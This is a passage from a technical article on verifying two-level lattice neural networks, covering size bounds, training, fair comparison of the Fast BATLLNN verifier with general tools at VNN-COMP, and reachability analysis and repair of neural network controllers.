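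N ≥ n! · ( Σ 2²ᵏ⁻¹/(n − k)! ) · (w/η)ⁿ, with k running from 1 to n

A follow-up by Ferlez and Shoukry (2021), in *Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, reduces this to

N ≥ n! · ⌈w/η + 2⌉ⁿ

With twelve grid cells along each state, the two formulas give:

| States | N, 2020 formula | N, 2021 formula | Limit on regions, 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
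| 2 | 2,880 | 392 | 77,029 |
| 3 | 425,088 | 16,464 | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| 4 | 82 million | 921,984 | 3 × 10²² |
| 5 | 20 billion | 65 million | 9 × 10³⁶ |

Here N itself grows exponentially with the number of states, and the region count then raises it to the n-th power.

The 2020 paper's example is an inverted pendulum with two states, and N ranges from 235 to 2,880 depending on the required accuracy. These numbers are small partly because the published grid spacings imply K = 0.1, which would let the torque vary by only 0.2 over the whole state set, although its allowed range is −6 to 6. In the paper's model, balancing the pendulum at angle zero takes a slope of more than 4.9. Using K = 4.9 in the formula for the most accurate case raises N from 2,880 to about 6.9 million. The 2021 formula gives about 700,000 for the same spacing.

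Such sizes guarantee that suitable weights exist for every controller within the slope limit, so a particular controller may need far fewer functions. For the same pendulum, Ferlez and colleagues trained a TLL network with 400 local linear functions to imitate an expert controller, and it met the specification in both simulated runs they show. Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that the formulas are too loose for choosing N. Training networks of several sizes and keeping the smallest that works is a better method. How large a network needs to be is also an open question for ordinary networks, and *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) studies it for linear systems.

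### What the architecture needs and what the file adds

Ladner and colleagues list up to 67 million parameters for the two-input TLL networks at VNN-COMP, but most of these are zeros added to fit the file format. A TLL network has many parallel paths, one for each minimum, while many verifiers accept only a stack of fully connected layers. The benchmark's export program therefore merges the paths into large matrices and fills the unused connections with zeros. Ferlez and colleagues call a similar conversion highly suboptimal in the Fast BATLLNN paper, but found no other form that most of the verifiers could read.

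A rough count for the smallest and largest networks separates the parts:

| | N = M = 8 | N = M = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that define the linear functions | 24 | 192 |
| Yes/no entries that define the selector sets | 64 | 4,096 |
| Non-zero weights and constants in the ReLU version | About 840 | About 53,000 |
| Parameters in the flattened file | 17,000 | 67 million |

The flattened matrices hold about 4(NM)² weights, which matches both figures in the last row. When N and M grow together, the file grows with the fourth power of N, while the space needed for the linear functions grows in proportion to N. A general verifier that multiplies the full matrices does over 1,000 times as many multiplications per pass as the non-zero weights require.

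File size is therefore a poor measure of the size penalty, and so is the number of ReLU units, most of which carry out fixed comparisons. N and M are better measures for a TLL network. The benchmark can't show how large N must be for a real task, because its networks are random and perform no task.

### What training fails to find

At any input, a TLL network's output equals one of its local linear functions, so a training example normally changes only that function. A function that doesn't supply the output for any example never changes. The pendulum network had 8,400 examples for 400 functions, or 21 each on average. With 2,880 functions, the average would be about three, just enough to determine each function's two slopes and constant.

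The selector sets are even harder to learn, because a function is either in a set or not, and gradient methods cannot move gradually between the two. Trying every possibility is impractical. *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (2020) gives an upper bound of M to the power M² on the number of lattice structures to search for a function with M pieces, which is about 6 × 10⁵⁷ for eight pieces. If a designer fixes the sets at random before training, the linear functions have to adapt to them.

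Training can still work well. *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks* cites earlier work in which networks with activation functions in min-max form did well at image classification. Those networks were not TLL networks, so a designer should test the training gap directly:

1. Build a TLL network with known weights, of about the size the task seems to need.
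2. Compute its output at many inputs and use these pairs as training data.
3. Train new TLL networks with the same N and M from several random starting points.

An exact solution exists, so a large remaining error must come from training or from too little data. If more data doesn't help, the designer can double N and train again. If the larger network succeeds, the extra functions made training easier, even though the task doesn't require them and they add to the verification time.

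A trained network can also be used to initialise a larger one. The new functions and selector sets should start as copies of existing ones. Ferlez warns against setting the new weights to zero, because a zero function or value would enter the minima and maxima and could change the output.

### Comparing two trained networks

These tests explain a loss, but the choice between architectures depends on how the trained networks compare on the actual task:

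1. Fix the task, the data, the list of requirements and the accuracy to reach. For a controller, accuracy should include how often simulated runs meet the specification, because a small average error can hide a few bad commands.
2. Train ordinary ReLU networks of several sizes from several random starts, and keep the smallest that reaches the target.
3. Do the same for TLL networks with increasing N and M, with the same effort spent on tuning.
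4. Record the number of ReLU units in the ordinary network, and N and M for the TLL network.
5. Check every requirement on both networks, using the general verifier for the ordinary network and the specialised one for the TLL network, and compare the total times. The list should include lower limits that hold.

If no TLL network reaches the target accuracy, there is no speedup to report for that task. The counting test and the known-weights test can then show whether size or training is the likely obstacle.

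Running the general verifier on the TLL network as well shows how much of the speedup remains after accounting for the change of architecture. Suppose the general verifier takes 500 seconds on the TLL network and the specialised verifier takes one, a 500-fold speedup. If the general verifier needs five seconds for the ordinary network of equal accuracy, switching to the TLL architecture makes verification only five times faster. If it needs half a second, the switch doubles the verification time.

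## Measuring the speedup fairly

The 2021 paper introducing Fast BATLLNN makes the best-known speedup claim for a specialised verifier. It reports that the tool was between 435 and 1,800 times faster than three general-purpose tools in tests. The size of this advantage depended on the time limit, the hardware and the versions of the general-purpose tools available that year. Those tools have since become much faster on the same family of networks, and the ratio today is probably below 100.

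### The 2021 experiment

Ferlez and colleagues took 240 random TLL networks from earlier work on verifying this architecture. Each has two inputs and one output, and there are 30 networks for each size N = M = 8, 16, 24, ..., 64. Each network had one requirement to check, a random upper or lower bound on its output when both inputs lie between −2 and 2. Each check had a time limit of 300 seconds.

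The general-purpose tools were α,β-CROWN, nnenum and PeregriNN, an earlier verifier by the same three researchers. The researchers ran the whole experiment twice in a virtual machine with 64 GB of memory, once with 4 processor cores and once with 24.

| Tool | Requirements decided, out of 240 | Fast BATLLNN's average speedup, 4 cores | 24 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast BATLLNN | 240 | | |
| nnenum | 193 | 960 | 435 |
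| PeregriNN | 186 | 1,000 | 500 |
| α,β-CROWN | 153 | 1,800 | 1,370 |

Fast BATLLNN decided all 240 verification problems in 17 seconds on 4 cores. The speedup range of 400 to 1,900 times in the paper's introduction is slightly wider than these results support.

All three ratios fell when the number of cores rose, partly because Fast BATLLNN became slightly slower. Its checks are so short that coordinating 24 cores probably takes longer than the extra cores save. α,β-CROWN also seemed to run slower with the extra cores, since it uses them only when it calls a mixed integer programming solver. If it was no faster on 24 cores, the fall in its ratio from 1,800 to 1,370 means that Fast BATLLNN's total rose from 17 seconds to at least 22. A single core count doesn't suit every tool, so it would be fairer to let each one use the number that suits it best.

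### What the time limit does to the average

An unfinished run has no running time, so anyone who computes an average must either assign it one or leave it out. Ferlez and colleagues do not state their rule. However, their numbers fit a simple one, which is to count each undecided requirement as 300 seconds and divide the total by 17 seconds:

| Tool | Undecided | Time for these at 300 s each | Total implied by the 4-core ratio | Left for each decided requirement |
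|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 47 | 14,100 s | 16,320 s | About 12 s |
| PeregriNN | 54 | 16,200 s | 17,000 s | About 4 s |
| α,β-CROWN | 87 | 26,100 s | 30,600 s | About 29 s |

The last column is rough because a rounding error of half a second in the 17 seconds would change it noticeably. The paper is also somewhat unclear about whether 17 seconds is the total for all 240 checks or the longest time for any one check. The table treats it as the total, an assumption supported by the plausible values in the last column.

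On this reading, runs that hit the time limit account for 85% to 95% of the general tools' total time. If the limit had been 600 seconds and the tools had reached no further verdicts, the ratio for nnenum would have been about 1,790 instead of 960. Scoring in the yearly SAT solver competition has a similar effect, because it counts a timeout as twice the limit.

The undecided cases would have taken longer than 300 seconds, so the published ratios understate the gap on this set of problems. But they don't reliably predict the speedup on any single check. nnenum usually finished within seconds, and otherwise it often didn't finish at all. It did not take 960 times as long as Fast BATLLNN on a typical network.

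Leaving out the unfinished runs biases the comparison the other way, because it removes the problems on which the general tool did worst. With the rough figures above and Fast BATLLNN's overall average of 0.07 seconds, the ratios on decided requirements would be about 160 for nnenum, 60 for PeregriNN and 400 for α,β-CROWN. These ratios may be too low, because Fast BATLLNN was probably faster than its average on the easier networks.

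Plotting the results avoids the choice. Ferlez and colleagues include a plot that shows, for each tool, the time limit needed to decide any given number of requirements. This plot gives more information than any of the averages.

### Networks, hardware and settings

The general tools received flattened networks full of zeros because most of them did not support parallel paths. The extra multiplications inflate the measured speedup, but a user in 2021 would have faced the same limitation.

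The hardware probably inflated the speedup ratio for α,β-CROWN, which is designed for GPUs. The paper lists the machine's processor cores and memory but no GPU. Without one, α,β-CROWN loses much of its advantage over CPU tools such as nnenum, which may explain why it came last. Fast BATLLNN and nnenum both run on the CPU, so the comparison between them is fairer.

It is harder to judge whether the settings were fair. Ferlez and colleagues set α,β-CROWN to split inputs, which is the right choice for networks with two inputs. They turned on a quick approximation in nnenum and left its other settings at their defaults. All the tools used 64-bit arithmetic. None of these settings looks designed to slow the general tools down. But the researchers knew their own tool better than α,β-CROWN or nnenum, and they report no search for better settings. PeregriNN was also their own, so it probably ran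 as intended.

The restriction to two inputs helps both the general tools, which use input splitting, and Fast BATLLNN's region search. With more inputs, the ratio for upper limits would probably grow, because only the general tools would slow down sharply. For lower limits that hold, both kinds of tool might fail to finish. The experiments with up to 30 inputs included no general tools, so they give no ratio for these cases.

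The paper also gives no separate results for upper and lower limits, or for requirements that hold and those that are violated. A user who mostly needs to prove lower limits can't tell from the averages how much faster such proofs would be.

If the thresholds followed their description, about 180 of the 240 requirements were violated in ways that random sampling would reveal. A program that only evaluates each network at 10,000 random inputs would then have decided more requirements than α,β-CROWN, which decided 153. Such a program is a useful extra baseline, because if it decides nearly as many requirements as a verifier, the test set contains too few proofs to measure the verifier's speed.

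### Start-up time

Seventeen seconds over 240 checks is 0.07 seconds each, and most verifiers take longer than that just to start. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 measured this by running every tool on trivial networks and taking its shortest time. Ladner and colleagues report these overheads:

| Tool | Start-up overhead |
|---|---|
| nnenum | 0.9 s |
| CORA | 1.0 s |
| vibecheck | 1.7 s |
| NeuralSAT | 3.2 s |
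| α,β-CROWN | 5.6 s |
| SobolBox | 7.4 s |
| PyRAT | 7.5 s |
| NNV | 8.2 s |
| ACT | 10.9 s |

Ferlez and colleagues do not say whether their times include start-up. For Fast BATLLNN they almost certainly don't, because it is a Python program built on charm4py, a parallel computing library, and such a program normally takes more than 0.07 seconds to load.

If the general tools' times include start-up, it hardly affects the published ratios. Starting α,β-CROWN 240 times at 5.6 seconds each would take 1,344 seconds, or about 4% of its total in the reconstruction above. Start-up matters far more for the specialised tool, Fast BATLLNN. One extra second per check would raise its total from 17 seconds to 257 and reduce its speedup over nnenum from 960 to about 64.

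Whether to count start-up time depends on how the user will run the verifier. The comparison should include it for an engineer who launches the verifier from the command line once per requirement. If a training program will keep the verifier in memory through thousands of checks, the comparison should exclude start-up time and keep the general tool in memory as well.

Loading the network is a separate step and can take longer than starting the program. The competition's overhead test does not show this because it uses trivial networks with tiny files.

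### The same networks at VNN-COMP

James Ferlez later built a competition benchmark, TLL Verify Bench, from a subset of the same 240 networks in the same flattened form, so that TLL-specific algorithms could be compared with general ones.

Fast BATLLNN was compared directly with other verifiers in 2023, when, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, all seven entrants attempted the TLL benchmark. The overall ranking does not show how they compared on that benchmark. Fast BATLLNN came seventh overall, but it entered only one of the ten scored benchmarks, each worth at most 100 points. The organisers had also just abolished the speed bonus awarded in earlier competitions.

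Kaulen and colleagues list no TLL-specific tool among the 2025 entrants, and none took part in 2026 either. The recent results therefore show how much general tools have improved, but they don't include the TLL-specific tools that the benchmark was meant to compare them with.

The 2026 benchmark had 32 networks and allowed about ten minutes for each. The running times rise in steps of four instances, so it probably contained four networks of each size. Ladner and colleagues publish the time for every instance, with start-up subtracted. The table gives these times in seconds for the smallest and largest networks:

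| Tool | Solved, out of 32 | Smallest networks, holds | Largest networks, holds | Largest networks, violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 32 | 1.0–1.2 | 7.5–7.6 | 1.6 |
| PyRAT | 32 | 0.2–0.4 | 15.2–15.8 | 11.7 |
| NeuralSAT | 32 | 11.0–11.3 | 15.4–15.5 | 4.7 |
| vibecheck | 32 | 1.9–2.0 | 34.5–34.7 | 2.4–2.5 |
| SobolBox | 32 | 23.5–24.2 | 70.5–71.4 | 9.1–9.2 |
| CORA | 31 | 2.7–3.9 | 382–441 | 3.5 |
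| Bright | 31 | 10.7–21.1 | 159–160 | 14.5–14.6 |
| NNV | 20 | 37–251 | Not solved | 15.2–15.3 |
| nnenum | 14 | 1.0–3.5 | Not solved | 43–51 |

The scores reflect little of the difference in speed between verifiers. CORA scored 96.9 and α,β-CROWN scored 100, but CORA took more than 50 times as long to complete the proofs on the largest networks.

Including start-up time changes the verifiers' ranking on small networks. On the first instance, PyRAT took 0.22 seconds and nnenum took 1.03 without start-up, but with it PyRAT took 7.7 seconds and nnenum took 1.9.

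The last column suggests that reading the network takes up part of the remaining time. For each of the first eight tools in the table, two violated requirements on different networks took almost exactly the same time, as one would expect if setting up the 67-million-parameter file took longer than finding the counterexample. A more compact file format could save most of that setup time without changing the verification algorithm.

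### How much of the speedup is left

In 2021, α,β-CROWN failed to decide 87 of the 240 requirements within 300 seconds. In 2026, it proved requirements on the largest networks in under eight seconds. The flattened format was the same in both years, so it alone cannot explain the earlier failures. The 2026 runs used a GPU, settings chosen by the tool's own developers and five years of improvements, and the data don't separate these effects.

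In 2021, Fast BATLLNN averaged at most 17/30 = 0.57 seconds on the 30 largest networks, even if the other 210 took no time. That average was presumably also higher than its 0.07-second average for all sizes. α,β-CROWN averaged 4.6 seconds on the four largest networks in 2026, so today's ratio is roughly between 8 and 65, compared with the 1,800 reported in 2021.

This estimate mixes different machines and different thresholds, and a newer computer would make Fast BATLLNN faster too. It also leaves out start-up time for α,β-CROWN and almost certainly for Fast BATLLNN. Even so, Fast BATLLNN is probably less than 1,000 times faster than a current general tool on two-input networks. Running it on the 2026 instances would settle the question. This has become easier because the organisers have published their evaluation platform, so anyone can repeat the competition's procedure on their own server.

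nnenum moved in the opposite direction. It decided 80% of the requirements in 2021 but only 44% in 2026, despite having twice as long for each. The likely reason is a different mix of verdicts. In 2026, nnenum found 11 of the 12 counterexamples but proved only 3 of the 20 requirements that hold, all of them on the smallest networks. A test set with more violated requirements would make it look much better.

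Surprisingly many of the 2026 requirements are true. Based on the benchmark's description of its random thresholds, only about a quarter should be, or 8 out of 32. The chance of getting 20 or more is less than 1 in 100,000, so the generator probably does not work quite as described. The same may apply to the 2021 thresholds, in which case random sampling would have decided fewer of them than the estimated 180.

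### When a solved count misleads

SobolBox solved all 32 TLL instances, but none of its 20 "holds" verdicts is a proof, because it only samples the network's outputs. These networks have only two inputs, so sampling rarely misses much, and the sound tools reached the same verdict in all 20 cases.

The method did less well on the image generators, which have five inputs. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each found 12 counterexamples and proved 8 requirements, leaving one of the 21 instances undecided. SobolBox found 10 counterexamples, scored for 9 "holds" verdicts and received two penalties, probably for answering "holds" on the two violated requirements it had missed. It scored for one more "holds" verdict than α,β-CROWN or vibecheck proved, because no other tool found a counterexample to it.

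A benchmark with few counterexamples makes such errors almost impossible to detect. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT received credit for proving all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images for which a search could find a counterexample, and warn that this version may not reveal unsound tools. ACT's result may reflect a real strength, but on a benchmark of distorted digit images it received penalties on seven of the eight violated requirements, so its "holds" verdicts deserve some caution.

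The competition's error counts combine wrong "holds" verdicts, which can lead someone to deploy an unsafe network, with invalid counterexamples, which waste time but are easy to catch. Ladner and colleagues count 94 errors for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum in the regular track. Most came from safeNLP (86 and 54), and none from the TLL benchmark. Agate has 955 errors, though its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug.

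Specialised verifiers need the same scrutiny as general-purpose ones. In 2023, the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou, a general-purpose verifier, was unsound on vision transformers. Marabou relied on the commercial solver Gurobi, which could report that no violating input existed when one was expected. Fast BATLLNN also relies on an external solver. It proves an upper limit when its linear programs have no solution, so if the solver wrongly reported them infeasible, Fast BATLLNN would wrongly report that the limit holds.

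Even a correct count of solved instances may mostly measure how easy the counterexamples are to find. n2v, a Python successor to NNV, found all 12 counterexamples on the TLL benchmark but proved no requirements. On a malware classification benchmark, the deliberately minimal SuperSimple solved 149 of the 150 instances. We would learn very little about a specialised tool's method from a perfect score on a benchmark like that.

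### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. **Choose requirements like the real ones.** Include requirements that hold by a small margin, and use the number of inputs that the application needs. For TLL networks, include enough lower limits that hold to measure their running time separately.
2. **Use at least two current general-purpose tools with different methods.** Add a simple search for counterexamples as a third baseline. If it decides nearly everything, the test set is too easy.
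3. **Spend equal effort on settings.** Tune all the tools, on a separate set of problems, or none of them.
4. **Give each tool suitable hardware of similar cost.** VNN-COMP lets teams choose among Amazon machines of equal cost, some with a GPU and others with more processor cores. Try several core counts for tools whose checks take only a fraction of a second.
5. **Let each tool read the network in its best format.** If a general tool needs a flattened version, record how much larger that version is and how long it takes to load.
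6. **Time start-up, loading and solving separately.** Then add up the parts that the intended use would repeat for every check.
7. **State the time limit and how many runs reached it.** Explain how the averages treat those runs, and give a second ratio for the requirements that both tools decided. If possible, plot the number of decided requirements against the time limit.
8. **Separate the results by verdict and by type of limit.** A single average can hide a fast search for counterexamples and a slow proof, or a fast upper-limit check and a slow lower-limit check.
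9. **Check the verdicts before comparing times.** Run the network on every counterexample. Compare the "holds" verdicts with those of a sound tool, and add some requirements with known violations. Leave out verdicts that rest only on sampling.
10. **Publish the time for every instance.** Readers can then apply their own time limit or rule for averages. Without such a table for the 2021 experiment, they have to reconstruct how it treated timeouts from three rounded ratios.
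11. **Time the general tool on an ordinary network that does the task equally well.**

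## Using fast checks inside a control loop

Ferlez and colleagues built Fast BATLLNN with controllers in mind, because a single safety proof for a controller can require thousands of checks. They chose box properties partly because reachability analysis, which tracks the states a system can reach, requires output ranges.

### Reachable sets

In the simplest model, the machine responds linearly to its state and to the controller's command:

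xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Bu(xₜ)

Here x is the state (positions and speeds, for example), u is the controller network, and A and B are fixed matrices. X₀ is the set of possible starting states, and X_t is the set of states the system can reach from X₀ after t steps. The system is safe for T steps if none of the sets from X₀ to X_T contains an unsafe state.

The exact sets quickly become complicated because the network transforms different parts of each set differently. Most methods therefore enclose the next set in a simple shape, such as a box, and start the following step from that shape. If no shape contains an unsafe state, the system is safe; otherwise the result is "unknown".

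Such proofs usually cover a fixed number of steps. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system ever reaches a target set, even for trivial plants (the machines being controlled) and ReLU networks of fixed depth with three inputs and three outputs. A proof can still cover unlimited time if the box for some step lies entirely inside an earlier box, because the system can then never leave the boxes already computed.

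### Finding a range with yes/no checks

Fast BATLLNN decides whether an output stays below or above a given limit. Bisection turns these verdicts into a range. Suppose the controller's largest command is 1.3, and the user knows only that it lies between −4 and 4:

| Check | Verdict | The maximum lies between |
|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 0 | Violated | 0 and 4 |
| u ≤ 2 | Holds | 0 and 2 |
| u ≤ 1 | Violated | 1 and 2 |
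| u ≤ 1.5 | Holds | 1 and 1.5 |
| … six more checks | | 1.297 and 1.305 |

Each check halves the interval, so ten checks reduce a width of 8 to 8/2¹⁰, or about 0.008. Finding the minimum takes another ten. The upper limit to use is 1.305, because a "holds" verdict supports it. If a "violated" verdict comes with an input, running the network on that input may raise the lower end of the interval and save a check or two. For a TLL network, M linear programs give the maximum exactly, so only the minimum needs bisection.

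### A time budget

Suppose an engineer divides the starting states into 1,000 cells, follows each cell for 20 steps, and uses 20 checks per step to find the range of a single command. That makes 400,000 checks:

| Time per check | Total |
|---|---|
| 0.07 seconds | About 8 hours |
| 2 seconds | About 9 days |

The faster time is Fast BATLLNN's average in the 2021 comparison, and the slower one represents a general-purpose tool. Both totals are illustrative and assume the checks run one after another. The cells are independent, so a computer can process many at once, and a GPU can batch thousands. A general-purpose tool may also need fewer than 20 checks, because bound propagation gives both ends of a range in one pass, although the range may be too wide to be useful.

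The engineer can also reuse results, since the plant and the controller stay the same from step to step. If the 1,000 cells cover every state that matters, the engineer only needs to compute one successor box per cell and record which cells that box touches. This takes 20,000 checks, or about 23 minutes at 0.07 seconds each, and following the recorded links for 20 steps takes almost no time. Reusing results this way adds error, because each step rounds the box up to whole cells.

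### How boxes add error

*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) uses a classic example in which the system only rotates. A square of states keeps its size as it turns, but after a turn by an angle θ, the smallest upright box around it is wider by a factor of

|cos θ| + |sin θ|

If the analysis draws a new box at every step, these factors multiply. For turns of 10 degrees, the box grows as follows:

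| Steps | Width of the box, relative to the true square |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 19 |

Shorter steps make this worse. With 200 turns of one degree, the square ends up at the same angle but the box is 31 times too wide.

A controller that pulls states together works against this growth. If the square also shrinks by 20% per step, the box shrinks by about 7% per step. But if the square shrinks by only 10% per step, after 20 steps it has 12% of its original width, while the box's width has more than doubled.

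One remedy is to use a different shape, the zonotope, which is the set of points reached by adding up several line segments. A linear step turns a zonotope into another zonotope. *Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups* (2026) notes that the linear part of a step then adds no error.

Another remedy is to bound several steps together. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes two extremes, which are to bound one step T times or to bound a single large graph containing T copies of the system. Many methods lie in between. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) encodes two steps at once when single steps give coarse results. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), which works backwards from a target set, finds that enclosing only the last set in a box stops errors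 from compounding but makes the optimisation problem harder. *TTT* (2024) automatically balances precision against time, and computed some reachable sets 20–70% faster than hand-tuned methods with the same error.

TLL tools are less suited to bounding several steps together. The second command is u(Ax + Bu(x)), which can combine any local linear function from the first step with any from the second. With N = 64, there are up to 4,096 functions after two steps and 262,144 after three.

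### Reachability with TLL controllers

In 2022, Ferlez and Shoukry proved that, for a linear plant with a TLL controller and a fixed number of states n, an algorithm can compute the exact one-step reachable set in time polynomial in the network's size. With one command, the set is a union of at most N²ⁿ/n! polytopes, up to a constant factor. Finding the polytopes' shapes multiplies the running time by N to the power 2ⁿ⁺¹, which is N⁸ for two states and N⁶⁴ for five. Computing only the exact box around the set avoids this factor, but the running time still grows as about N²ⁿ⁺³.

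The theorem covers a single step. Each polytope becomes a starting set for the next step, so the number of polytopes can multiply. With two states and N = 64, there can be up to about 2 million polytopes after one step and 4 × 10¹² after two. Enclosing all the polytopes in one box after each step leaves a single starting set for the next.

Their tool, L-TLLBox, computes such boxes in four steps:

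1. Put a cube around the current set of states.
2. Use bisection with Fast BATLLNN to find the range of the controller's commands on the part of the set inside the cube.
3. If the range is narrow enough, multiply it by B, add the range of Ax on the cube, and enlarge the next box to include the result.
4. Otherwise, halve the cube in every direction and repeat steps 2 and 3 on each of the 2ⁿ smaller cubes.

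The splitting is necessary because step 3 bounds Ax and Bu(x) separately. For example, in the system xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + u(xₜ) with u(x) = −0.5x and x between −1 and 1, the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but adding the separate ranges of x and u(x) gives −1.5 to 1.5. Cutting the input range into pieces of width 0.1 narrows this to −0.55 to 0.55.

The printed pseudocode for L-TLLBox is not safe to copy because it stores the controller's output limits as the next state's limits, leaving out both Ax and B.

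Ferlez and Shoukry also state that the error depends only on the chosen tolerance and the plant, not on the controller. This is true of a single step, measured against the exact bounding box, but over several steps the error also depends on the controller. In the system above, the controller with slope −0.5 halves any earlier error at each step, while one with slope 3 would quadruple it.

If the plant takes only one command, splitting is unnecessary. Each coordinate of the next state has the form a·x + b·u(x), where a is a row of A and b is a number. For positive b, this equals

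max over j of ( min over i in sⱼ of (a·x + bℓᵢ(x)) )

which is a TLL network with the same N and M. For negative b, the negative of the coordinate has this form. Fast BATLLNN can therefore bound the next state directly, with no error beyond the bisection tolerance. The same rewriting works for any weighted sum of the state variables. Since the tool accepts convex polytopes as input sets, an engineer can use slanted limits that turn with the system instead of upright boxes, which should remove much of the wrapping error. With two commands, the sum of two TLL outputs may need N² local linear functions, so splitting becomes more attractive.

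### The measured comparison

Ferlez and Shoukry tested L-TLLBox against NNV's approximate reachability method on 40 networks from the TLL competition benchmark, ten each for N = M = 8, 16, 24 and 32. Every system had two state variables, one control input and randomly generated matrices A and B. Both tools had to track the system's reachable states for three steps on one processor core, with a limit of four days per problem.

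L-TLLBox finished all 40 problems, while NNV finished 11 (the ten smallest and one with N = 16). On those 11, L-TLLBox was 32 to 5,392 times faster, and its final boxes had 0.08 to 1.42 times the area of NNV's.

The largest ratio comes from the single problem with N = 16, which took L-TLLBox about 25 seconds and NNV about 39 hours. L-TLLBox computed three steps in that time, so each took about eight seconds, compared with the 1.4 seconds budgeted above (20 checks at 0.07 seconds each). At that rate, the same 1,000 cells and 20 steps would take about two days instead of eight hours. The hardware differs, but splitting probably explains part of the gap, and the single-command rewriting would have avoided the splitting.

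NNV is also a weak baseline for these networks, as its TLL results at VNN-COMP 2026 showed. A closed-loop tool using the same kind of bounds as α,β-CROWN would be a much harder test.

### Repairing an unsafe controller

When verification finds an unsafe state, the usual response is to retrain the network, which can break behaviour that was safe before. *Safe-by-Repair* (Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2021) instead edits the local linear functions of a TLL controller and leaves its selector sets unchanged.

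Their method starts with a set of states from which the controller is known to be safe for T steps, and one state outside that set from which it is unsafe. A program first identifies the local linear function that supplies the command at that state. It then solves two convex optimisation problems:

- The local problem changes this function as little as possible while making the system safe from that state.
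- The global problem changes the other functions as little as possible while ensuring that the network still uses the repaired one there. The repaired function must be the smallest in one selector set, and every other set must contain a function that is no larger.

Limits on the new slopes and constants bound how far the system can move in T steps, which is meant to preserve the original guarantee. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the method can fail even when a repair exists.

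The test case was a simulated car with three states and a controller with N = 50 and M = 10. Santa Cruz and colleagues created a fault by altering 25 of the 1,850 training examples so that the car would steer into a forbidden area. The repair took about 8.4 seconds, and the car then stayed safe in a 50-step simulation.

The repaired state is only 0.001 metres from the forbidden area. The printed solution makes the car turn at about 9.9 radians per second, more than one and a half full turns per second, while it moves at 0.3 metres per second. By the car's equations, any repair at this state needs a turn of at least 6.5 radians per second. A real controller would need to cap its commands, and a realistic cap would make this repair impossible.

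The method also repairs one state at a time, so nearby states may still be unsafe. The engineer has to verify the controller again after each repair, and a fast verifier makes this loop more practical.

### General closed-loop tools in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks with neural network controllers. Most of the plants are nonlinear and run in continuous time, so the tools must also check how the system behaves between commands, which L-TLLBox does not do.

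Three of the tools track how the current state depends on the starting state, which limits the error that boxes would add. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, a curved version of zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, which consist of a polynomial and an interval that bounds the remaining error. JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller acts continuously instead of at fixed time steps, which changes the problem. On the single pendulum, immrax found a violation of the requirement that the other three proved.

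These are the times in seconds for some of the requirements that at least one tool proved:

| Benchmark | States | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with rotating weight (TORA), ReLU controller | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | Unknown | 67 | 825 |
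| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | Unknown |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 412 | 135 | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |

All the tools ran on the same server, but their developers chose settings for each benchmark. The controllers are small, with fewer than 1,000 units and at most five hidden layers.

The two navigation controllers do the same task, but the developers trained one on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified that controller about 180 times faster than the other. Training a network for verification can therefore produce a speedup comparable to some claimed for specialised verifiers, without a special architecture.

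For TORA, JuliaReach divided the starting states into 240 boxes and followed them one after another for 20 steps. This took 66 seconds, or 0.014 seconds per box and step, including the computation for the nonlinear plant. JuliaReach computes the output set directly, while bisection with twenty Fast BATLLNN checks at 0.07 seconds each would take 1.4 seconds, 100 times as long. However, the TORA controller is a small ordinary network, and JuliaReach's zonotopes would probably give much looser bounds on a TLL network with thousands of comparisons. Fast BATLLNN can still be the better choice for a controller that is already a TLL network, but its speed alone is a weak reason to adopt that architecture.

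### Which benchmarks a TLL-only method could express

L-TLLBox needs a linear plant and a TLL controller, and none of the 12 benchmarks has both in a form it accepts. Only two, VerticalCAS and spacecraft docking, have linear plants. VerticalCAS is an aircraft collision-avoidance system with nine ReLU networks, each of which scores nine possible advisories. The system follows the highest-scoring advisory, so a verifier has to compare outputs instead of bounding each one. The spacecraft docking controller uses tanh units.

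A TLL method could still bound the controller's output while another tool handles the plant. Whether this is possible depends on the controller's units:

| Units in the controller | Benchmarks | Exact TLL form? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | VerticalCAS, one of three TORA controllers | Yes, but possibly very large |
| ReLU, then tanh at the output | Navigation | Yes, up to the tanh |
| Sigmoid or tanh | Attitude control, quadrotor, docking, the other two TORA controllers | No |
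| Not stated by Sasaki and colleagues | Cruise control, unicycle, single pendulum, double pendulum, airplane, CartPole | Only if piecewise linear |

The navigation controllers end in a tanh. Because tanh always increases, a verifier can find the output range by bounding the value before the tanh and then applying tanh to both ends of that range.

The unicycle controller's size could be a bigger problem. It has four state inputs and one hidden layer of 500 units. If those units are ReLUs, they can divide the state space into up to 2.6 billion regions, so training a new TLL controller would make more sense than converting the existing one.

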